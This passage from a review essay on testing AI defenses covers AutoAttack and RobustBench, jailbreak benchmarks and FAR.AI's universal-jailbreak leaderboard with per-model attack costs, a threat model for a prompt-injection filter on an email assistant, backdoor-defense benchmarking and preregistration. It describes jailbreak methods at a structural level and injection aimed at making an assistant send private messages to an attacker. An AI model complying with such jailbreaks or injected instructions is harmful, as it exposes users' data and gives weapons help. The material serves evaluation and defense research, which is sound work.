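In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found that even authors who tried to follow the guidelines could badly overestimate their defenses. Croce and Hein blamed the lack of a test that works without hand-tuning for each defense, so they built one called AutoAttack.

The first step was to fix two weaknesses in projected gradient descent. One is that its step size is fixed, even though the best size differs between models. The revised version starts with large steps and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, it halves the step size and continues from the image with the highest loss so far.

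The other weakness is the usual loss function, cross-entropy. When a model is almost certain of the correct label, the gradient of this loss is so small that a computer may round it to zero. Multiplying all of a model's scores by 1,000 changes none of its labels, but it can make the model look immune to attack. Croce and Hein therefore added a loss that depends only on how the scores compare with one another:

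DLR = −(*z*_correct − *z*_wrong) / (*z*₁ − *z*₃)

Here *z*_correct is the score of the correct label, *z*_wrong is the highest score among the wrong labels, and *z*₁ and *z*₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. If the correct label scores 10 and the next two score 6 and 2, the loss is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2), or −0.5. Multiplying every score by 1,000 doesn't change the loss. The loss turns positive once the model picks a wrong label. On one CIFAR-10 model, replacing cross-entropy with the new loss reduced accuracy under attack from 79.7% to 41.2%.

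AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts a picture as misclassified if any of them succeeds. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 models that don't use randomness. The last column shows how many of the 49 published accuracy scores each attack lowered on its own.

| Attack | How it searches | Scores lowered |
|---|---|---|
| Improved gradient descent, cross-entropy | Follows the gradient toward any wrong label | 21 |
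| Improved gradient descent, new loss | Aims at each of the nine likeliest wrong labels | 45 |
| FAB | Looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label | 39 |
| Square Attack | Tries random changes without using the gradient | 17 |

Together, the four attacks lowered 48 of the 49 scores. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8 of those. One MNIST model fell from 64% to 0%. The only score that did not fall had originally been measured using a gradient attack with 180 restarts. AutoAttack measured 44.0% for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, close to the 45.8% in their paper.

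Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a "minimal test" for new defenses and didn't consider it the strongest possible attack, so a high score against it doesn't show that a defense is strong.

### RobustBench

An earlier website, RobustML, listed defenses and relied on volunteers to attack them, which didn't happen often enough. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) instead ran AutoAttack on every model submitted to its leaderboard. It also fixed the attacker's limits, so a defense's authors can't choose ones that suit their model. The attacker knows everything about the model and may change each pixel by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or 4/255 on ImageNet. A separate CIFAR-10 ranking limits the ℓ₂ distance to 0.5.

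The leaderboard excludes three types of defense: those that make the gradient zero, those that use randomness, and those that solve an optimization problem for each picture they classify. All three can make standard attacks fail without making the model more robust, so a fair test needs an attack designed by hand. These rules exclude thermometer encoding and random resizing, which both failed when Athalye and colleagues attacked them, but also randomized smoothing, which comes with a proof of robustness. Croce and colleagues accept that the exclusions may bias the leaderboard, and say they value reliable scores over covering every defense.

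AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of a defense that meets the rules. The software therefore flags suspicious results, and anyone may submit a stronger attack. The leaderboard then shows the lowest accuracy that any attack has reached. For the top three CIFAR-10 models in 2021, extra attacks by the models' developers lowered AutoAttack's figure by at most 0.06 percentage points.

This made it possible to compare defenses that authors had tested in different ways, but only against attackers who make tiny changes to pixels. Carlini and colleagues concede that limiting attackers this way doesn't match real threats. They argue that the limit is still suitable for a minimum test, because a model that can't withstand tiny changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too.

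### Benchmarks for language models

Language models have no limit like 8/255 and no attack as dependable as AutoAttack, so benchmarks for them mostly standardize the requests and the scoring. HarmBench and JailbreakBench, both from 2024, provide fixed lists of forbidden requests and a standard way to judge the answers. JailbreakBench also keeps a public archive of jailbreak prompts so researchers can rerun one another's attacks. AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks for agents, uses ordinary code to check whether an agent did what the attacker wanted.

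These benchmarks don't specify how hard the attacker should try. On AgentDojo, the defense MetaSecAlign looked strong against fixed attacks but failed against attacks found by search. An author could publish either result as an AgentDojo score.

Results also depend on how many messages the attacker may send. *Proprietary problems*, a study by Cisco, which sells security products, compared single-message attacks with longer conversations on 15 models. Attack success rates differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight of them. In longer conversations, the rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4 and by more than 54 points for Gemini 3 Pro, while Amazon's three Nova models resisted attacks better. The rate for one Grok model was 45 points lower with its reasoning mode on, so reports should also state the model's settings.

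*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies and found no single procedure that testers apply consistently to the leading models. Organizations still use different threat models, numbers of attempts and judges. The 2025 guide by Vassilev and colleagues at least gives them a common vocabulary. It classifies attacks by the stage of a model's life they target and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, but it sets no limits or passing scores.

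### From test results to a decision

A company also has to decide whether its safeguards are good enough to release a product. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in 2025, divides this into five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and under what assumptions.
2. List the safeguards. Some limit what users can get from the model, some keep attackers from using it at all, and some maintain the others over time.
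3. Collect evidence, such as results from red-teaming or tests on existing datasets, and have outsiders gather or assess it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, since people will find new jailbreaks.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and share the reasoning with outsiders.

The fifth step is the hardest, because a red-teaming result such as "seven hours to a jailbreak" doesn't show how much harm will follow. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes a way to connect red-teaming results to harm, developed with Redwood Research, MATS and MIT. It is an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

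The following numbers are invented. A developer decides that its assistant may contribute to at most two additional serious cyberattacks a year. Red-teamers measure how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer combines this with what it knows about real attackers, and estimates that 1,000 people a year will try to misuse the assistant and that 5% will get through before they give up or lose their accounts. Tests of the model's abilities suggest that its help raises an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 3%. The expected number of additional attacks per year is

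1,000 × 0.05 × (0.03 − 0.01) = 1

This is below the limit, so the developer releases the assistant. Later, someone posts a jailbreak online, and the share who get through rises to 50%. The estimate is now ten additional attacks a year, so the developer has to fix the jailbreak or restrict access.

The 5% is the least well-supported number here. Red-teamers can measure how long an expert takes, but not how many real attackers would keep trying for that long. UK AISI's example uses an "uplift model" to estimate how much the extra effort discourages misuse, and the estimate is only as reliable as the model's assumptions. Writing out the calculation lets critics dispute a particular number. The developer also has to set the acceptable level of risk in advance and keep checking the risk after release, for example through a bounty program.

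### FAR.AI's minimum standard

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, set a common test for the leading companies' models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the test and the Minimal Standard for Safeguards behind it. The standard requires a model to resist common jailbreak techniques that other companies' safeguards already stop.

Timm and colleagues collected 67 attack components, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. The components include 23 basic ways to present a forbidden request, 21 additions that make the model more likely to comply, 17 ways to disguise the content, and 6 follow-up messages. They can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program chose 1,000 of these combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

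There were 72 requests in each of five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues tested in three stages. A combination first had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests in an area, and then on at least 12 of 24 others. In the last stage, it ran on all 72 and counted as a universal jailbreak for that area if it succeeded on at least 54 (75%).

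| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-guided combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one area, compared with 6% of the random ones. The expert hadn't tailored them to any model, so someone who did could probably find more.

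An answer counted as a success only if three automated graders agreed that it complied, stayed on topic and contained enough of the harmful details. Timm and colleagues compared the graders with human judgments on 600 answers. The graders wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes, so the count of universal jailbreaks is probably too low.

This matters most for biology, where the graders missed a third of the successes. The misses can't have been spread evenly across combinations, because ten expert-guided combinations passed for biology on the older Grok 4.3. If they had been, even a jailbreak that always worked would have scored only 67%, below the threshold. Still, the misses may partly explain why random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. Better safeguards probably also contributed, since all four companies'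 systems blocked most plain biology requests before the model could answer.

The test doesn't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. It also doesn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

### What the dollar figures mean

For Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cost is the amount spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. That implies total spending of about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini.

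This doesn't work for a model with no universal jailbreaks, because it would mean dividing by zero. For those, Timm and colleagues imagine an attacker who tries combinations one at a time, tests each on a few requests and tests the promising ones further. Leaving out a correction for near-duplicates, the expected cost is

price per request × requests per combination × *V*/*W*

where *V* is the number of combinations and *W* is the number that work. If none worked, they set *W* to about 3. A set of combinations that contains three working jailbreaks on average has only a 5% chance of containing none, since *e*⁻³ is about 0.05. They therefore conclude with 95% confidence that an attacker using this method would have to spend at least $14,200, if there is a jailbreak to find. They give the same minimum for every model and area without a success, so it can't show whether Claude Fable 5 is safer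 than GPT-5.6 Sol.

FAR.AI says the cost of breaking the models varies more than a hundredfold, but this compares results from two different calculations. The second calculation puts the cost for Grok 4.5 at between $102 and $206 in the four areas where the search succeeded, which makes the gap at least 70 to 140 times, depending on the area. The models ranked in the same order under all the settings Timm and colleagues used.

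FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), also overstates one result by saying that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every area tested. In the technical report, $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that works in at least one area, and no combination was universal for biology on that model. The cheapest area was hacking, at $24. All these figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

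### Attacks the standard leaves out

Timm and colleagues excluded all attacks that adapt to a model's responses, because running them on so many requests would have been too expensive. They plan to add these attacks later. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI says that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible.

The omission makes a large difference. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but in the same month UK AISI reported finding them in every round. UK AISI's testers could adjust their attacks and had extra access. Passing FAR.AI's test therefore shows that a company has dealt with well-known techniques, but it is weak evidence of how the company's model would do against a skilled attacker.

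Gray Swan, a company that organizes public red-teaming contests, has since tested newer models differently. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In November 2026, that chance for chemical weapons was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after about 50 tries on the first model and 12 on the second. These figures can't be compared with FAR.AI's, because getting one harmful answer is much easier than finding a jailbreak that works on 75% of requests.

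A shared measure of jailbreak severity would make such results easier to compare. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed one modeled on the scores security experts give software flaws, as Ferreira reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (2026).

### Which failures a standard would catch

The six causes that let failures through in the authors' own tests differ in how well a shared standard can deal with them.

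| Cause | Would a shared standard catch it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only static attacks | Only if it includes a search for new attacks | MetaSecAlign did well against fixed attacks and failed against a search |
| Attacks too weak | Often | AutoAttack lowered 13 of 49 published scores by more than 10 points |
| A secret the attacker can work out | Only if someone checks the threat model | AI-Guardian appeared four years after the 2019 guidelines warned about such secrets |
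| Small datasets or models | Yes, by requiring larger ones | Most backdoor defenses that Abad and colleagues ran failed on ImageNet |
| Unreliable graders | Partly, since everyone would share the same errors | FAR.AI's graders missed 23.6% of successes |
| Mistakes in code or measurement | Often, if outsiders run the test | Sabre's attack code had a bug that its authors missed |

Standards therefore help most against careless testing. They help less when breaking a defense requires an attack that nobody has thought of yet, as was the case for many of the defenses that Tramèr and colleagues retested in 2020.

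AutoAttack uses the same search method to make new adversarial examples for each model, while FAR.AI gives every model the same prompts. A language-model test closer to AutoAttack would use the same attacking program and number of tries for every model, as Ma and colleagues did in AutoDojo with six rounds of rewriting. This would cost more to run per model but would catch defenses that stop only familiar attacks.

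### Training for the test

One objection is that developers will train their models to pass any fixed test. Ulurmak and Kurban connect this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. A company could train a model on FAR.AI's 67 components and pass without making the model any harder to attack in other ways.

Some training for the test is welcome when the test is a minimum standard. FAR.AI wants companies to block the techniques in the test, and users are safer when they do. If a company has seen the test and its model still fails, that is strong evidence of poor safeguards. But the more a company has prepared for the test, the less a pass shows about other attacks.

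Test designers can make it harder to tune a defense to a known test. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, although this prevents outsiders from checking the questions' quality. FAR.AI can draw new combinations from the more than 100 million available, but a model could still learn to recognize the components. Croce and colleagues invite outsiders to attack the models on their leaderboard with methods the leaderboard doesn't include.

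A fixed search method also holds up better than a fixed list of attacks. The model that Mądry and colleagues trained against a gradient search lost only a little accuracy when Croce and Hein attacked it with other searches, but MetaSecAlign, which was trained on known attacks, failed against new ones. Even so, Carlini and colleagues advise against testing a model only with the attacks it was trained on.

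### A threat model for one defense

Authors can state a precise threat model even if their field has no standard one. The example below is for a hypothetical filter that protects an email assistant from prompt injection. It allows slightly more than the 800 queries at which one of Nasr and colleagues' searches stopped, and a program scores the attacks so that nobody has to judge whether they worked.

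| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| System | Version 1.2 of the filter, with one named version of a language model and its settings |
| Attacker's goal | Make the assistant send a private message to an address the attacker chose |
| Knowledge | Everything about the filter, including its weights, but only the name of the language model |
| Access | Can email the user and experiment on a private copy of the assistant, but can't change the user's requests |
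| Budget | 1,000 test runs per scenario, 40 hours of expert work in total, and up to 20 emails to the user in each scenario |
| Claim | The attacker succeeds in at most 10 of 200 scenarios, where one successful email is enough |
| Scoring | A program checks whether a private message reached the attacker's address |
| Ordinary use | The assistant completes at least 95% of the tasks it completes without the filter |
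| Not covered | False summaries, stolen user accounts, and later versions of the language model |

An attacker who stays within these limits and succeeds in 11 scenarios refutes the claim. An attack that needs 2,000 test runs per scenario exceeds the limits, so it doesn't refute the claim, but it shows roughly how much more effort it takes to break the filter.

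## 2020 to 2026: preregistration

A precise threat model is of little use if researchers can change it after the test. Suppose attackers succeed against the email filter in 14 of 200 scenarios, when its developers had expected at most 10. The developers could raise the limit to 15, drop a few scenarios in which attackers succeeded, or report a different measure, and readers would not know. Preregistration exposes such changes because researchers publish the claim, the test plan and the result that would count as failure before they run the test, usually on a website that records the date.

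A registered report adds peer review to preregistration. Researchers submit their question and methods to a journal before they have any results. If reviewers approve, the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan.

### Choosing the result after seeing it

*Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (Bell and Kampman, 2021) describes how machine learning researchers can try several ideas on a benchmark and publish only the most promising. They can also pick the dataset or the measure of success afterwards. These practices can produce misleading results even if nobody cheats. If someone tests a useless defense on 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and each has an independent 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck, the chance of at least one improvement is 64%.

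Language models make this kind of search easy. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested whether models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate toward it. She ran 2,430 versions of the experiment, varying the model, the instructions and the treatment of outliers, among other choices. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none or the reverse. An author could even report three models from different companies that agreed, and their agreement would look like a check on the result.

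Researchers who test a defense make similar choices, including the model, the attack prompts, the grader and the number of retries. Vaccaro wants them to register all these choices, along with how many versions they tried beforehand.

### Evidence from medicine and psychology

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had funded to test drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main measure, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

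Registration may have had this effect by preventing researchers from choosing the main measure after seeing the results. Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure, and without registration, researchers could have made that the main measure and reported a success.

But the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. For example, ordinary heart care improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute became more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin say that their study can't show cause. Many of the later trials were also probably under way before the US registry opened in 2000, since 18 of the 25 had received their first funding before then.

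Other medical studies disagree on whether registered trials report favorable results less often. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of cancer drugs favored the new drug as often as unregistered ones. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration* found favorable results in 64% of registered trials and 89% of unregistered ones, though only 35 trials were unregistered.

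In psychology, *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 152 ordinary papers with 71 registered reports. Each paper's first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Scheel and colleagues think less biased reporting is a plausible reason. But researchers chose their own format, and they may prefer registered reports for ideas they already doubt. Registered reports also combine a fixed plan with a journal's promise to publish, so the gap doesn't show how much either would achieve alone.

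Both comparisons measure how often researchers report success, not how often they are right. They make it plausible that preregistration would reduce the number of defenses with near-perfect results, but they give no basis for predicting by how much.

### Trials in machine learning

In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, hosted a workshop for papers submitted without results. Reviewers judged the argument and the experimental design, and authors ran the experiments after acceptance. According to NeurIPS's *The pre-registration experiment*, the organizers worried that the field rewards only papers that beat the previous best score, so researchers leave out negative results and other groups waste time repeating the same experiments. The proceedings, PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2020), contain 23 papers, two of them about robustness.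 In *The pre-registration workshop*, Albanie, Henriques and colleagues announced a second workshop for 2021 after several requests.

The workshops didn't change normal practice. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI conferences and journals still don't require preregistration, and *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) calls preregistration "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation".

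*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) adapts preregistration to machine learning, where researchers can't describe a finished model in advance because they improve it by trial and error. It splits registration into two steps. Before training, researchers register the question, the data and the measure of success. Before the final test, they register the finished model, any changes of plan, and whether they have already looked at the test data.

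Six PhD students tried preregistration on the task of predicting depression from a survey of teenagers. Several had to be reminded to commit to one plan rather than list options. Three said that if the final score was disappointing, they would change the model and use the test data again. Two thought they should be able to keep updating the registration, which would defeat its purpose. Six students are too few to show how common these responses are, but defense authors face the same temptation when an attack succeeds. They can patch the defense and rerun the attack, but the second result is weak evidence of how the defense would handle new attacks.

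Natural language processing (NLP) researchers have also debated preregistration. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) responds to a 2021 proposal to adopt it. The paper accepts that preregistration could help separate tests of a prediction from exploration, and that early review could spare researchers some expensive experiments. But most researchers use public datasets, so they can look at the data first and then register a prediction they know will succeed. Registration might also push people toward safe ideas, or let them claim an idea publicly without doing the work.

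One of their objections doesn't apply to defenses. They point out that negative results are harder to publish for good reason, because a single good result can show that a technique sometimes helps, while showing that it never helps would take endless experiments. But a single permitted attack is enough to refute a claim that a defense is robust.

Søgaard and colleagues would require preregistration only where a false positive could do serious harm. That would cover a defense a company may rely on to protect users, but not early experiments with a new idea.

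A preregistered plan can still contain mistakes. Gringras registered a study of how the software around a language model affects its scores on safety tests, and later realized that one set of questions didn't measure a safety property. He added a replacement in a dated addendum and kept the original questions as a comparison, so readers can see what he changed and when.

### A faulty setting in BackdoorBench

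A recent study of backdoor defenses illustrates how preregistration works in this field. BackdoorBench, a public benchmark, reports how often an attack still works after a defense and how much the defense reduces the model's accuracy. On some backdoored models, several defenses appeared to raise accuracy. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) traced this to how BackdoorBench had trained those models.

Developers usually lower the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes a model, toward the end of training so that the model settles. For three of its sixteen attacks, BackdoorBench copied a learning-rate schedule from much longer training runs. The first reduction was due after 100 passes through the data, but BackdoorBench stopped training at that point, so the models never settled and their accuracy was low. Defenses that include further training on clean data then raised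 accuracy by completing the training, and BackdoorBench credited the improvement to the defenses.

To test this explanation, Xu and colleagues trained a never-poisoned twin of each model, with the same settings and random seed, and ran the same defense on it. If *Q* is accuracy on ordinary pictures, the cost to the twin is

*Q*(twin before the defense) − *Q*(twin after the defense)

The twin has no working backdoor, so any gain on it can't come from removing one. BackdoorBench doesn't accept a poisoning rate of zero, so most twins were trained on 50,000 images that included ten poisoned ones, too few to plant a working backdoor. Twins trained with no poisoned images gave nearly the same results.

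Xu and colleagues then swapped the training schedules of two attacks, WaNet and BadNets, and changed nothing else. The table shows the twins' accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over eleven random seeds and three defenses: fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD.

| Twin of | Training schedule | Before the defense | After the defense | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | Faulty (original) | 91.5% | 93.3% | +1.8 |
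| WaNet | Corrected | 94.2% | 93.4% | −0.8 |
| BadNets | Normal (original) | 93.7% | 93.2% | −0.5 |
| BadNets | Faulty | 91.1% | 93.2% | +2.1 |

The defenses brought every twin to about 93%, wherever it started. In 131 of 132 cases, whether they seemed to help or harm depended on the schedule. The pattern also appeared with other networks, on CIFAR-100, and in a second software toolkit.

Xu and colleagues read 48 papers on backdoor defenses and found two whose claims not to reduce accuracy depended on the faulty models. One of these defenses, TSBD, was applied to a matching model that had never been poisoned. It raised that model's accuracy by 1.1 points under the faulty schedule and lowered it by 2.6 points under the corrected one. Comparisons between defenses on the same attack barely changed, since all the defenses had started from the same model.

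The benchmark can also understate how much a defense degrades properly trained models. With the BadNets attack, the reported loss from the defense SAU was 1.4 points, but the twin lost 2.7. These results don't show whether a defense removes the backdoor.

### How Xu and colleagues registered their tests

Xu and colleagues wrote 25 registrations and gave most predictions a probability. They gave the two reversals in the table probabilities of 75% and 70%, and both happened. But roughly 40% of the 90 or so predictions in the main series failed at least in part, although most had probabilities between 55% and 85%. Some counted as failures because the attack didn't work well enough to test them. For example, all four predictions about repeating the schedule swap with less poison failed, partly because most backdoors didn't form at the lowest dose.

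They also list six decisions they made after data existed. One was to exclude a run in which SAU had cut a twin's accuracy to 50.6%. Without that run, SAU's average accuracy loss in that test was 2.4 points, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 3.3. With it, the average loss was 10.7 points, with an interval of −12.3 to 33.6. Excluding a failed run may be reasonable, but readers need to know about it when it changes the result this much.

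Xu and colleagues kept the registrations themselves, which is a weakness. The only evidence for the dates is the times typed into the files and, for later registrations, records from their own computers. They provide the files only on request. They also acknowledge that they already knew the results for the original schedules when they registered the swap. An outside registry such as the Open Science Framework, which Gringras used, would have provided independent evidence of the dates. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, also used that registry and lists its departures from its plan.

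The main evidence for the finding about the schedule is the experiment, which anyone can repeat by changing the same setting. Preregistration adds some assurance that Xu and colleagues didn't pick the result from many failed attempts. It wouldn't have revealed the original mistake, because researchers could have preregistered a test of their defense on BackdoorBench and followed the plan exactly without noticing the faulty schedule.

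### A draft registration for a defense

The next table is a draft registration for the hypothetical email filter, using the limits already set out. The authors would submit it to an outside registry after finishing the filter but before the final test. Registries such as the Open Science Framework let authors keep a dated plan private until they are ready to publish, which helps if they worry about someone taking their idea.

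| Part | What the authors commit to |
|---|---|
| Claim | With the filter on, attackers make the assistant send a private message to their address in at most 10 of 200 scenarios |
| Threat model and attacker budget | The knowledge, access and limits already stated for the filter, including 1,000 test runs per scenario and 40 hours of expert work |
| Attack methods | Two named outside testers choose the methods, including at least one search that learns from the filter's responses |
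| Check on the attack | The testers must succeed in at least 150 scenarios with the filter off, or the test is void |
| Stopping rule | Testing ends when the testers have used the whole budget or succeeded in 11 scenarios, and never because early attacks failed |
| Failure threshold | The claim fails at 11 successes, or if the assistant completes less than 95% of the ordinary tasks it completes without the filter |
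| Scoring | A program registered with the plan checks where each message went, and a crashed run is repeated once and then counted as a success |
| Earlier tests | The authors list every attack they tried during development, with its result |
| Later attacks | A new attack within the limits counts against the claim whenever someone invents it, and a repaired filter needs a new registration |

The stopping rule matters because authors who can stop at any time may stop when the result looks good. Stopping at 11 successes is harmless because the claim has already failed, but it leaves the full success rate unknown.

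The rule on later attacks treats the test result and the claim separately. If the testers succeed in 6 scenarios, the filter has passed its registered test. If someone succeeds in 30 scenarios within the same limits a year later, the test result is still accurate, but the claim is false. The authors should add the new result to the registration so that people who find the original paper also find the attack.

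*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed standard for reporting AI evaluations, would make preregistration easier to check. Researchers would report whether they published a dated design, including the planned methods, level of access and rules for choosing tasks, before they built the evaluation.

### What 300 failed attacks show

Authors may also want to register a simpler test, in which they draw 300 attacks at random from a collection and count how many succeed. If the true success rate is *p* and the attacks are independent, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

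*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If none of about 300 attacks succeeds, researchers can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of attacks.

This limit applies only to attacks from the same source. If the collection is a public archive of jailbreaks, the result applies to other jailbreaks in that archive, not to new attacks written by someone who has studied the defense. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise, but it still wouldn't cover adaptive attacks like those of Nasr and colleagues, which worked against all twelve defenses they studied.

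The 300 attacks also have to be independent. If they are 30 rewordings each of ten techniques, and rewording makes no difference, they count as only ten attacks. If all ten fail, the attack success rate is probably below 26%.

### What preregistration would have caught

Among the six causes of missed failures, preregistration would help most with mistakes in code and measurement. If Sabre had registered a check that accuracy falls to the level of guessing once an attacker can turn every digit gray, its results would have failed that check. Registering a version of the defense would also have settled much of the later dispute, because each new version would have been a new claim instead of a correction to the old one.

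Registering an automated grader stops authors from switching to whichever grader gives the best result. Gringras found that scoring answers by keywords instead of with a language model would have created, reversed or overstated four of his five exploratory findings. But registration doesn't fix a bad grader. If a plan lists MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, readers can easily see if the paper omits the ImageNet results, but authors can leave ImageNet out of the plan. Registration also wouldn't catch a defense that relies on a secret an attacker can work out, as AI-Guardian did, unless someone questioned the threat model.

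Most of the failures came from testing defenses against static or weak attacks, and preregistration does little to prevent this because authors can register such attacks. The *k*-winners-take-all evaluation could have been preregistered with the same attacks, followed the plan exactly and honestly reported the same accuracy. The retest would still have broken the defense, and registration might even have made the original figure look more trustworthy. Requiring the attack to work on an undefended model wouldn't have helped either, since ordinary gradient attacks work well on undefended networks.

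Registered reports offer a better chance of catching a weak attack plan, because reviewers see the plan while the authors can still change it. A reviewer could have asked for an attack that averages gradients over many nearby pictures, since researchers had used averaging against randomized defenses in 2018. But registered reports depend on reviewers with the time and skill to spot such weaknesses, and the reviewers of Sabre and AI-Guardian missed problems visible in the papers. The draft registration therefore names outside testers and leaves most of the choice of attack to them.

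## 2001 to 2026: adversarial collaboration and outside attackers

Outside testers can find attacks that a defense's authors missed, but the authors may then object that the test was unfair or that the code was out of date. The dispute over Sabre continued this way through three versions of the code. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design the test together and agree beforehand on what each result would mean.

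### The bank teller experiments

*Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) used adversarial collaboration to study a well-known error in reasoning. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had asked people about a fictional woman, Linda, who was outspoken and had cared deeply about social justice as a student. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

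Kahneman believed people made this error because Linda resembles their picture of a feminist. Ralph Hertwig suspected that the wording partly caused it, since "and" can join two separate groups, as in "the shop sells books and records". He predicted that the error would disappear if people estimated numbers instead of probabilities and read the clearer phrase "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", while Kahneman predicted that it would remain. Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter and collected the data.

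Participants estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fit a description. Different groups received different descriptions, so the error shows up as a higher average estimate for feminist bank tellers than for bank tellers. The two sides designed the first experiment together, and each side could then propose one more.

| Experiment | Other occupations or interests to estimate | Bank tellers | With "and" | With "and are" |
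|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, joint | One | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2, proposed by Hertwig | None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 3, proposed by Kahneman | Five | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

With the clearer phrase, the error disappeared in the second experiment but not in the first or third, which nobody had predicted. Kahneman concluded that the first and third experiments had ruled out Hertwig's explanation. Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one factor but thought it was too early to dismiss. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a 2021 replication that found the error for Linda but not for a second fictional character, and found no support for the ambiguity explanation.

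The method was older than Mellers and colleagues had thought. In an *Erratum* (2001), they apologized to Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke, who had published a similar collaboration in 1988.

### Two theories of consciousness

A much larger collaboration, the Cogitate consortium, tested two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. According to integrated information theory (IIT), consciousness depends on how strongly a network influences itself and arises mainly in the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the front of the brain plays a central part.

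Supporters of both theories helped write the plan, published as *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023). They and a neutral group agreed on the predictions, the criteria for passing or failing, and how to interpret each outcome. Neutral teams then collected and analyzed the data. For two of the three kinds of brain recording, they tuned their analysis on a third of the participants and ran the final test on the rest.

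Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025). The teams recorded the brain activity of 256 people looking at faces, objects and letters, each shown for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds.

| Question | IIT's prediction | GNWT's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity show what a person sees? | Most clearly at the back | Also at the front | Both areas showed whether it was a face or an object, but the front showed little about which way a face was turned |
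| How long does the activity last? | As long as the picture is visible | A burst when the picture appears and another when it disappears | Activity at the back lasted as long as the picture, and the front had no second burst |
| Which areas synchronize? | Areas at the back, throughout | The front with sensory areas, briefly | The planned measure supported neither theory, while an additional one found brief links that fit GNWT better |

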